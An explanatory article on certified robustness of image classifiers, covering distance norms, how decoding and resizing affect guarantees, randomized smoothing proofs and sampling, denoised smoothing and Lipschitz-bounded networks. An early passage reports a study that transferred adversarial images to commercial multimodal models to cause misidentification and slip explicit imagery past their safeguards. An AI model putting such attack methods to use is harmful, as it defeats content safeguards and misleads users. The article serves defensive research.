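# Certified robustness of image classifiers under re-encoding and preprocessing

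## What a robustness certificate promises, and what happens to an image before classification

An image classifier, almost always a neural network, assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. A robustness certificate is a proof that, for one particular picture, no change below a stated size can alter the label. The proof applies to the array of numbers that the network receives, but users send image files. Before the network runs, other software decodes the file, shrinks and crops the picture, and rescales its pixel values. Each of these steps can make a given change larger or smaller, so a guarantee that holds for the array may not hold for the file. Working out how much of the guarantee carries over takes a separate argument for each step.

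People want such a proof because of adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies them. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to two groups working independently. Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks, and they formulated the search for a suitable alteration as a minimization problem. Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example".

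Image models are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial models with a method about ten years old. They altered photographs to mislead publicly available CLIP models, which match pictures to text, then sent them to commercial models whose weights they had never seen, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make a model mistake one person for another or to get explicit imagery past it, they measured success rates between 22% and 100% across six models.

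Most defences are backed only by test results. In adversarial training, the best known of them, engineers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to classify those correctly too. But they can only approximate the worst alteration of each picture, so a stronger search may find a worse one. Brau and colleagues describe a pattern of defences that worked against known attacks and then failed against stronger or just better-tuned ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that such a test shows only that a specific attack failed to find an adversarial example. A certified defence relies instead on an argument that covers every change below the stated size, including untested ones.

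### How small is small?

Let the differences between two images form a list δ, with one entry δᵢ for each colour value. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of that list, √(Σδᵢ²). The L∞ distance is the largest absolute difference, max |δᵢ|, however many values change. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences, Σ|δᵢ|.

The units cause more confusion than the formulas. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and classifier code usually divides by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. This also divides all three distances by 255. An L2 distance of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale is therefore 127.5 on the 0–255 scale. Cohen and colleagues print the 0.5 as 127/255.

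A typical input for a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 could change one value by half its range, or change every value by 0.5/√150,528, about 0.0013, which is a third of one level on the 0–255 scale. An 8-bit file can't store a change that small, because its smallest step is a whole level. The same budget allows a one-level change to 16,256 values, roughly 11% of the image.

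| Change to a 224 × 224 × 3 image | L2 | L∞ | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value moves by 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every value moves by 0.0013 | 0.50 | 0.0013 | 194 |
| 16,256 values move by one level (1/255) | 0.50 | 0.0039 | 64 |
| Every value moves by one level | 1.52 | 0.0039 | 590 |
| Every value moves by four levels | 6.09 | 0.016 | 2,361 |

Changing every channel value of a 224×224 RGB image by one level out of 255 moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.5, with values scaled to [0, 1]. Hardly anyone would notice the change, but it is three times a certified radius of 0.5. Compression and other operations that alter the whole image can therefore easily exceed that radius.

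An L2 guarantee converts into guarantees for the other distances, though weakly. The L2 distance never exceeds the L1 distance, so a certified radius of 0.5 in L2 also holds as a radius of 0.5 in L1. In L∞, the same certificate guarantees a radius of only 0.0013, the change to each pixel value when an L2 distance of 0.5 is spread evenly across the image.

### The certificate itself

A number R > 0 is a certified radius for a classifier f at an image x if f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ whose distance from x is less than R. Each image has its own certified radius, and the nearest image with a different label may lie much farther away. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, call a certificate sound if no label change exists within the radius, and complete if one exists within every larger radius. Safety depends on soundness, since a sound but incomplete certificate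 only understates the classifier's robustness.

In use, the operator computes the radius R around whatever image arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. The guarantee still applies because distance is symmetric. If the attacker moved a photograph by less than R, the original lies within R of the altered version and has the same label. The operator never receives the original, so they cannot check the distance and have to assume a limit on it. Security researchers call such an assumption a threat model. It specifies which changes an attacker can make and where in the system the attacker makes them.

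A certificate also guarantees less than people tend to assume. Brau and colleagues stress that it establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A network that confidently misclassifies a photograph can have a large certified radius, and the certificate then guarantees the same wrong prediction throughout the neighbourhood.

Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5 with a classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. Tuning for larger radii, they got 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Results on smaller images are higher. For CIFAR-10, which has 32 × 32 images in ten classes, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports 84.5% at 0.25,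 78.2% at 0.5 and 40.5% at 1.0, with an ordinary accuracy of 90.1%. Part of that gap comes from how the radius is calculated. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, so an L2 distance of 0.5 spread evenly changes each of them by more than two levels, seven times as much as in a 224 × 224 photograph.

Certificates also differ in how certain their guarantees are. *Robust Privacy* (2026) sorts the methods into deterministic ones, which conservatively over-estimate the range of outputs a network could produce near an input, and probabilistic ones, which hold except with a failure probability that the user picks. Networks with a known Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can enlarge a distance, give deterministic certificates. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote of the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the image, gives probabilistic ones. Cohen and colleagues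 set the failure probability at 0.1% and used 100,000 noisy copies per image. For the 500 ImageNet photographs they certified, the expected number of wrong certificates is therefore at most 0.5. The failure probability comes from sampling the noise, so a cleverer attacker does not raise it.

All of this assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Jin and colleagues found adversarial examples inside radii that a program had computed slightly too large because of rounding. Strictly speaking, a certificate is sound only if it holds for the program as it actually runs, with rounding.

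### One photograph, from upload to label

Suppose someone uploads a phone picture, 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, as a JPEG, a format that saves space by discarding fine detail. The platform may save the picture again at its own quality setting before doing anything else, and this re-encoding usually changes pixel values.

Next a decoder turns the file into an array of 36 million whole numbers between 0 and 255. These values can depend on the decoder, because the JPEG standard does not require decoders to agree bit for bit, as *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) notes. The common Python libraries PIL and OpenCV produce different values from the same file. *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* (2018) adds that the machine-learning library TensorFlow may use a fast or an accurate decoding routine depending on the system it runs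 on.

Resizing comes next. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) describes the usual method, which shrinks the picture until its shorter side has a set length and then crops a square from the middle. With the common settings of 256 and 224 pixels, the phone picture shrinks to 341 × 256, so each pixel replaces about 137 original ones. The crop then keeps the central 224 × 224 pixels and discards about 42% of the resized picture.

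The software then divides each pixel value by 255 and standardizes each colour channel by subtracting the channel's average over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation. For ImageNet the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225, so a change of 0.010 in a red value becomes a change of 0.044. After this rescaling, the network computes its scores and returns the label with the highest one.

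An attacker can step in at several points along this path, and a researcher can measure a radius at any of them.

| Point on the path | Form of the image | Who can alter it there |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted image | a file; 36 million whole numbers once decoded | anyone who can upload |
| After the platform's compression | same dimensions, slightly different values | someone with access to the stored copies |
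| After resizing, cropping and division by 255 | 150,528 numbers from 0 to 1 | someone who runs the classifier directly |
| After standardizing | 150,528 numbers from about −2.1 to 2.6 | someone who runs the classifier directly |

The model input is the array that reaches the certified classifier, so it depends on which preprocessing steps the engineers count as part of the classifier. Cohen and colleagues wanted radii in ordinary pixel units, so they made standardization the first layer of the network and added noise before it. To compare their method with other groups' networks, they had to follow those groups' preprocessing, and they warned that the resulting CIFAR-10 radii were not comparable with the others in the paper. In one comparison, the preprocessing divided every channel by 0.225, so a radius of 0.5 after the division corresponds to a radius of about 0.11 before it.

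Laboratory attacks mostly modify the model's input directly, which is rarely possible outside the laboratory. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) treats access to the input of the preprocessing stage, for instance through a compromised camera, as more realistic. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) build their threat model the same way in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*. Their attacker can only submit images and read the returned labels, and they measure the attacker's changes on the submitted image. They write the preprocessing as a function t and the deployed system as f ∘ t, which applies t first and then the classifier f.

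A certificate covers f in a ball around t(x), but the operator wants one for f ∘ t in a ball around x. The first ball lies in the model's input space, which has 150,528 dimensions, and the second in the space of submitted images, which has 36 million. Between these spaces, t can shrink or stretch distances. Repainting the margin that the crop discards changes the submitted image enormously but leaves the model input unchanged, apart from slight blending at the edge of the crop. Standardizing stretches every change more than fourfold. Whether any radius holds at x, and how large it is, therefore depends on t.

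### Accidents and attacks

Some changes to an image between the file and the pixel array happen without an attacker. In *SysNoise* (2023), researchers trained networks with one image-loading library and tested them with others. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified 76.39% of ImageNet test pictures correctly. It lost about one percentage point when only the decoder changed and up to 1.69 points when only the resizing method changed. In a second experiment, which used a different library for training, one change of resizing method lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.57% to 72.09%. Adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than ordinary ones when decoding or resizing changed.

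None of those networks had certificates. If a certified network receives a re-encoded image that differs from the original by a distance below R, the label cannot change. If the distance is above R, the certificate does not apply, but without an attacker the label will probably stay the same, because small harmful perturbations rarely occur by chance, as Brau and colleagues observe. An operator who has both copies can subtract one from the other to check whether the distance is below R.

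Attackers choose their changes deliberately, and they can exploit the preprocessing itself. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker prepares a large picture that turns into a different picture when software shrinks it. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) attacked the scaling step and the network together, and found that most existing defences against scaling attacks were ineffective against the combined attack.

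Preprocessing can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. In experiments by Sitawarin and colleagues, a standard attack needed an average L2 change of 3.7 to fool a network without preprocessing, and as much as 28.5 when images were resized or compressed first. This advantage disappeared once the attacker used a few hundred queries to identify the preprocessing steps and adapted the attack to them.

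The same effect weakens the small perturbations people add to their own photographs to spoil AI editing, because the editing software shrinks the photograph by a factor they do not know. In *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much one such perturbation changed the edited result, using LPIPS, a learned score of visual difference. The effect fell from 0.157 at full size to 0.044 after a threefold reduction. When they optimized the perturbation for whichever scale was currently weakest, its worst-case effect on two recent editors was 2.3 to 2.4 times that of the strongest published alternative. An attacker can plan for the resize in the same way, so a certificate for the whole system has to cover every image someone might submit, which cannot be established by subtracting one copy from another.

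## How randomized smoothing certifies a radius

For a large network, nobody can calculate exactly how far a photograph is from the nearest image with a different label. Randomized smoothing avoids this calculation by building a second classifier, which returns the label the network assigns most often to noisy copies of the photograph. A small change to the photograph shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so each label's share of the copies can change by only a limited amount. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind and used it to certify an ImageNet classifier. Li and colleagues later enlarged the certified radius, and Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the label shares alone.

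### The theorem

Call the network f, the base classifier. Let ε be Gaussian noise that adds an independent random amount, with standard deviation σ, to each of the d values in an image. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give under that noise:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c).

Suppose that f gives the top class c_A with probability at least p_A, and gives each other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A ≥ p_B. Then g(x + δ) = c_A for every change δ with an L2 length below

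R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

The theorem assumes nothing about f. The network can have any architecture or size, jump abruptly between labels, and even make random choices. The formula uses only the two probabilities, so f can also include other software, such as a noise remover or a preprocessing step, and the proof still applies. The guarantee covers only g, and f on its own may be as fragile as before.

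### Why the worst case is a half-space

For a fixed change δ, the proof compares noisy copies of the original image x with noisy copies of the altered image x + δ. The operator knows that f assigns c_A to at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. The proof must then establish the smallest share of the noisy copies of x + δ that f could assign to c_A.

Let S be the set of images that f labels c_A. Since f could be anything, S could be any set that holds a share p_A of the first cloud. Someone designing f to make the guarantee fail would fill S with images that are common in the first cloud and rare in the second. At an image z, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is

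exp([δᵀ(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2] / σ²).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it is lowest on the side facing away from δ. So the designer fills S from that side until it contains a fraction p_A of the first cloud. This makes S a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

The half-space is the worst case because any other set with the same share of the first cloud has at least as large a share of the second. Such a set must leave out some images inside the half-space and include some outside it. Every image outside has a higher ratio than every image inside, so the swap can only raise the set's share of the second cloud. Statisticians call this argument the Neyman–Pearson lemma, from 1933, and use it to find the best test for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from.

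What remains is arithmetic in one dimension. Along the direction of δ the noise is an ordinary Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) beyond x. Moving the centre of the cloud by δ brings it closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, and the half-space then holds a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the second cloud. In the example above, a change of length 1.0 leaves the top class with at least 63% of the votes, and a change of length 1.16 brings the minimum down to 50%. The mirror image of the argument gives the most that a rival class could reach, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The top class stays ahead as long as its minimum exceeds the rival's maximum, and solving that inequality for ‖δ‖ gives R.

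The half-spaces also show that R cannot be improved without knowing more about f. For any change longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier that has exactly the stated probabilities at x but whose smoothed version changes its label. If f is a linear classifier with two classes, smoothing does not change its labels, and R equals the true distance to the boundary.

A shorter proof, which appeared soon afterwards, shows that Φ⁻¹ of each class's vote share is a Lipschitz function of the image with constant 1/σ, so it changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ when the image moves by δ. The top class's value can fall by that much while a rival's rises by the same amount, so the lead shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖/σ and stays positive while ‖δ‖ < R.

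### Estimating the radius by sampling

For a neural network, p_A has no formula, so the operator estimates it by running the network on noisy copies of the image. Cohen and colleagues use the following procedure.

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound p_A on the candidate's true probability.
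4. If the bound is 1/2 or less, abstain.
5. Otherwise return the candidate and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The second step uses fresh copies because the label that wins a small sample often wins partly by chance. Reusing the same votes would overstate its probability.

The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. For k votes out of n, the bound is the value of p at which k or more votes would occur with probability exactly α, the operator's chosen failure probability. If the true probability were lower, a count this high would be even less likely. For the same share of votes, fewer samples give a smaller bound and therefore a smaller radius. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, 990 votes out of 1,000 certify a radius of about 0.99, while 99,000 out of 100,000 certify about 1.145, close to the 1.16 that an exact probability of 0.99 would give.

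The formula in the last step has only one probability because the procedure sets p_B to 1 − p_A, as if all the other votes went to one other class. This keeps the certificate valid but is sometimes too conservative. If the top class had a probability of 45% and no other class exceeded 5%, the theorem would give a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5, but the procedure would abstain.

The number of votes limits the certified radius even when the votes are unanimous. If all n copies get the same label, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on that label's probability is α^(1/n), because a class with that probability would win every vote with probability α. For 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of that is 3.81. With σ = 0.5, the radius therefore cannot exceed 1.91, however stable the network is. Certifying a radius of 2.0 at the same σ would take about 218,000 unanimous votes.

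Answering ordinary queries takes far fewer samples than certifying. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies and got 65% of the labels right. This faster procedure also abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. Inside the certified radius, an attacker cannot make another class the true winner but can bring the vote close to a tie, so that the system often returns no label.

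### Choosing the amount of noise

The radius is proportional to σ, but increasing σ also obscures the image. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically changes each value by half the range from black to white. Over a 224 × 224 colour image, the noise has an L2 length of about 194, more than 160 times the radius of 1.16 that it certifies. A network can still recognize many objects through this noise because it is random and largely averages out, whereas an adversarial change is small but aimed in a single direction.

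| σ | ImageNet accuracy without an attack, 2019 | Largest radius, 10,000 votes | Largest radius, 100,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.60 | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.20 | 3.81 |

The accuracies come from Cohen and colleagues, and the radii are calculated from the formula with α = 0.001. A classifier with σ = 0.25 has the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 but cannot certify any image at 1.0. One with σ = 1.0 can certify radii above 3.0 but misclassifies more than half of the unaltered photographs. The operator has to choose σ before the images arrive because the theorem compares two noise distributions of the same width.

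All of these radii are small for attacks that change every pixel slightly. An L2 radius R, spread evenly over d values, comes to only R/√d in L∞, and √d is 388 for a 224 × 224 photograph. A radius of 1.16 allows a change of 0.0030 per value, less than one level on the 0–255 scale, and the largest radius in the table, 3.81, allows two and a half levels. Changing every value by four levels has an L2 length of 6.09, which is larger than any radius in the table. A better proof could not certify a larger radius from the same vote shares, because for every change longer than R, some base classifier with those vote shares has a smoothed prediction that changes.

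High resolution reduces the L∞ radius less than √d suggests, because larger images remain recognizable under more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image produces a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise's standard deviation. An operator could therefore use four times the σ on the larger image and keep its content as recognizable as that of the smaller one. R and √d would both grow fourfold, leaving the L∞ radius unchanged, whereas at a fixed σ it would fall to a quarter.

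### Removing the noise before classifying

An ordinary network isn't trained on heavily noisy images and classifies them poorly, so its smoothed version has low vote shares and tiny radii. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images. They reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, compared with 16% for the method of Lecuyer and colleagues. Later training methods, such as adversarial training of the smoothed classifier and ensembles of several networks, raised this to 57%.

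In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which runs each noisy copy through a network that removes noise (a denoiser) and then through an unmodified pretrained classifier. The theorem still applies because the two networks together count as f. The denoisers of the time blurred or distorted images too much, and the method certified only 33% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5.

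Better denoisers came from image generation. A diffusion model generates pictures by removing Gaussian noise step by step, and it is trained to predict the noise in a noisy picture. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put such a model in front of a large pretrained classifier without training either. A diffusion model takes as input images of the form √α·x + √(1 − α)·noise, where this α is a number that falls as the steps get noisier. To put the smoothed images in this form, they picked the step at which (1 − α)/α equals σ² and multiplied the noisy image by √α. They also halved the radius, because diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance compared with a scale from 0 to 1.

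Removing all the noise in one pass instead of hundreds took less computation and was more accurate. The researchers' explanation is that a denoiser running step by step starts to add details that were not in the original image, and these can belong to the wrong class. The one-pass method certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, with 82.8% accuracy on unaltered images. At a radius of 3.0, it certified 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best specially trained networks.

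In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) addressed the errors that the denoiser leaves in the image. After one denoising pass, the image equals the original plus σ times the difference between the true noise and the predicted noise, and the classifier was never trained on images with this kind of error. They searched for noise that produces especially misleading errors and fine-tuned the classifier on the resulting images. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) removed the separate denoiser. They trained one network to give similar internal representations to an image and to noisier versions of it, then fine-tuned it to classify.

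| ImageNet, certified accuracy (%) at L2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 | 500 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 | 1,000 |
| Lei and colleagues | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | – | 500 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 | 100 |

The last row has the highest numbers, but they come from only 100 photographs, so the 74% has a standard error of more than four points and its lead over 71.1% could easily be chance. A more informative comparison is with the paper's own baseline, a classifier fine-tuned on ordinary denoised images, which got 68% at radius 0.5 and 59% at 1.0. The choice of classifier matters about as much as the method. When Lei and colleagues reran the 2022 diffusion method with a smaller classifier, it certified 61.0% at 0.5 instead of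 71.1%.

On CIFAR-10, the 2019 networks reached a certified accuracy of 43% at a radius of 0.5 and 22% at 1.0. Carlini and colleagues raised the accuracy at 0.5 to 65.5% after fine-tuning, and Hedayatnia and colleagues raised the accuracy at 1.0 to 46.6%. The Gaussian-mixture method from 2026 is well ahead at 0.5, with 78.2%, but behind at 1.0, with 40.5%.

### Noise that depends on the image

Some images remain recognizable under heavy noise and others do not, so a single σ suits few of them. But choosing σ separately for each image could invalidate the guarantee, because an attacker's change could lead the system to choose a different σ, and the theorem would not cover the new vote.

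Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that choosing σ separately for each image keeps the certificate valid as long as the choice is constant throughout the certified ball. They use the Lipschitz argument because earlier work had shown that the Neyman–Pearson argument lets σ vary only a little. To certify that the choice is constant, they smooth it too. A small network picks σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, under noise of a fixed strength, and a vote over its picks determines σ. A second vote, using noise of the chosen σ, determines the label. Each vote has a certified radius, and the final radius is the smaller of the two. Because either vote can fail, each is allotted half of the permitted failure probability. The guarantee still holds for each image, and the proof checker Lean has verified the argument.

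On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues report relative improvements of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 over Multiscale, an earlier method that also varies the noise. The absolute gains are smaller. At radius 0.5, the rise is from 55.8% to 60.6%, or 4.8 percentage points. The plain diffusion method with σ fixed at 0.5 did better at all three radii.

| ImageNet, certified accuracy (%) at L2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
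|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The zero at 2.0 comes from the sample size, since 10,000 votes at σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.60. Dual smoothing avoids that drop to zero and stays close to the better fixed setting at the smaller radii, which is useful to an operator who does not know how large an attack to expect. On these figures, a fixed σ is the better choice if the operator does know. On CIFAR-10, dual smoothing was behind the best fixed σ at a radius of 1.25 (17.8% against 19.5%) but ahead at 1.75 (8.8% against 7.3%).

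### The price of sampling, and attempts to cut it

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 votes on a graphics card of the time. At that speed, certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take more than 1,500 hours. Diffusion models make each vote slower. On a newer card, Lei and colleagues measured 3 minutes 52 seconds per image for the 2022 diffusion method with only 10,000 votes, and 52 minutes for a variant that denoises in several steps and takes a majority of the results.

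The simplest way to reduce running time is to take fewer votes. When Lei and colleagues cut the votes from 100,000 to 10,000, the running time of the smaller network they compared fell from 53 seconds to 6, and its certified accuracy at 0.5 fell from 63.0% to 62.6%. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives an approximate formula for how the sample size affects the radius, so an operator can choose the number of votes beforehand. Other researchers stop sampling early on easy images, using confidence bounds that remain valid when the stopping time depends on the votes. Dual smoothing instead increases the running time by about 60%, from 14.1 seconds to 22.6. All of these methods keep a guarantee for each image, because each certificate is still computed from fresh votes about that image.

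Three proposals from 2026 replace most or all of the votes with methods that need less computation, which changes the guarantee. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the outcome of the vote from a clean image. One run of the surrogate replaces up to 10,000 runs of the base classifier. The surrogate's predictions can be too high, so *RRISE* measures how much it overestimates the top class's probability on a separate set of calibration images. It uses those errors to set a single correction, large enough for nearly all the calibration images, and subtracts it from every later prediction. If the corrected probability exceeds 1/2, the system puts it into the usual formula and returns a radius.

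RRISE's certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing's, and after roughly 100,000 queries it had saved as much computation as its training used. But its guaranteed error rate is an average over images drawn from the same source as the calibration set. Ordinary smoothing's failure probability applies to any individual image, even one an attacker has chosen, whereas RRISE's depends partly on the random draw of images. The surrogate could therefore badly overestimate the radius for one unusual kind of photograph and still meet its overall target. The guarantee also doesn't cover images an attacker has altered, because they aren't random draws from the calibration source.

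*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) deals with the altered images directly. Its proxy certificate is a test that takes little compute, such as checking whether the network's top score on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set on calibration images so that, on average, at most a share α of future images pass the test even though an attack has changed their label. Only the original photographs have to resemble the calibration set, because the calibration uses the bounds from smoothing to allow for the worst change an attacker can make within the radius. According to the paper, this guarantee again holds only on average, not for any particular image, class or group of images.

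In a test on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, with α at 5%, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 votes certified 70.1% of the images, counting right and wrong labels alike. The proxy certified 56.1% with a single run of the network, plus 50 runs to determine the label. A second system, which runs the full vote when the proxy rejects an image, certified 72.4% with an average of 829 runs per image. Only the images that went to the full vote have an individual guarantee, because the system accepts the proxy's approvals without checking them.

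Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, claim the usual formal guarantees. They approximate the network near the image by a linear function, use this to calculate how the noise would spread the class scores, and sample from a simple distribution fitted to that spread. On small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, this ran up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing. However, their Clopper–Pearson bound accounts only for the error of sampling from the fitted distribution, not for the difference between that distribution and the real network's votes under noise. Their radius is a guarantee for each image only if a separate argument bounds that difference, and a linear approximation can be far off for a deep network under noise as strong as σ = 0.5.

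## How Lipschitz-bounded networks certify a radius

Randomized smoothing needs thousands of votes because it assumes no limit on how fast the network's scores change as the image changes. Engineers can instead build a network whose scores provably change no faster than a known rate. A single run of such a network gives both a label and a certified radius.

### From margin to radius

Suppose a network F turns an image into a list of scores, one per class, and has Lipschitz constant L in the L2 norm, so changing the image by δ changes the list by at most L‖δ‖. The margin m is the gap between the highest score and the second highest.

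For the label to change, a rival has to close the gap. Let v be the change in the list of scores. A change of a given length closes the gap fastest when all of it goes into the two leading scores, lowering one by ‖v‖/√2 and raising the other by the same amount. The gap then shrinks by √2‖v‖, which is at most √2·L‖δ‖. So the label cannot change while

‖δ‖ < m / (√2·L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama used this formula to certify networks in 2018. Suppose L = 1 and the scores are 2.1 for cat, 1.4 for fox and 0.3 for car. The margin between cat and fox is 0.7, so the radius is 0.7/1.414, or 0.495. In the worst case, a change of that length lowers cat by 0.35 and raises fox by 0.35, and the two tie at 1.75. Car is 1.8 behind cat and could not tie with it before a distance of 1.27, so the radius is determined by fox, the runner-up.

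With L = 2, the same scores would certify only 0.247. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the radius, because L and the margin both grow tenfold. A large margin alone therefore doesn't guarantee a large certified radius. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. For an ordinary ResNet-56, the margin starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network, meaning one whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, has a certified radius of about 0.24.

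### Why ordinary networks get useless radii

If one layer enlarges distances by a factor of at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, together they enlarge them by at most L₁L₂. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give the short proof in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer, x ↦ Wx + b, is the spectral norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and has constant 1. Multiplying the layer constants therefore bounds the Lipschitz constant of any network made of such layers.

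The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far too large a bound, because it is exact only if each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. In a deep network, the overestimates multiply. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. Together the two layers leave every vector unchanged, so their combined constant is actually 1.

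In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) calculated a product of 2.34 × 10¹⁰ for ResNet-110, an ordinary 110-layer network. With that constant, a margin of 1 certifies a radius of 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The steepest change they found by searching near actual images was only 235. Training on heavily noisy images lowered the steepest change they found to 3.8 but raised the product to 1.32 × 10¹¹. The measured values can't replace the product in a certificate, because the search may have missed a steeper change. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for large networks.

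The product is much closer to the measured value for networks designed for certification. For LiResNet, one such network, the product was 37 and the measured value was 22.

### Layers with constant 1

If every layer has Lipschitz constant 1, the product of the constants is 1 at any depth. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm achieves this, but the resulting matrix shrinks every direction that the original stretched less than the maximum. A signal that each layer halves drops to about a thousandth of its size after ten layers, and the margin drops with it. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, for which WᵀW = I. These preserve the length of every vector, so no direction shrinks and the product bound is tight for the linear layers.

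Ordinary training does not keep a weight matrix W orthogonal. Parseval networks, from 2017, add a penalty that grows as WᵀW moves away from I, which brings the weights close to orthogonality without guaranteeing it. Most later designs compute W from unrestricted parameters with a formula whose result is always orthogonal. For example, the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ) is orthogonal for any square matrix θ, so training can adjust θ freely. The formula has to be evaluated for every layer at every training step.

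Convolutions, which apply one small set of weights at every position in an image, take extra steps to make orthogonal. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduced BRONet, which uses a Fourier transform to turn each convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at every frequency, then makes each matrix orthogonal.

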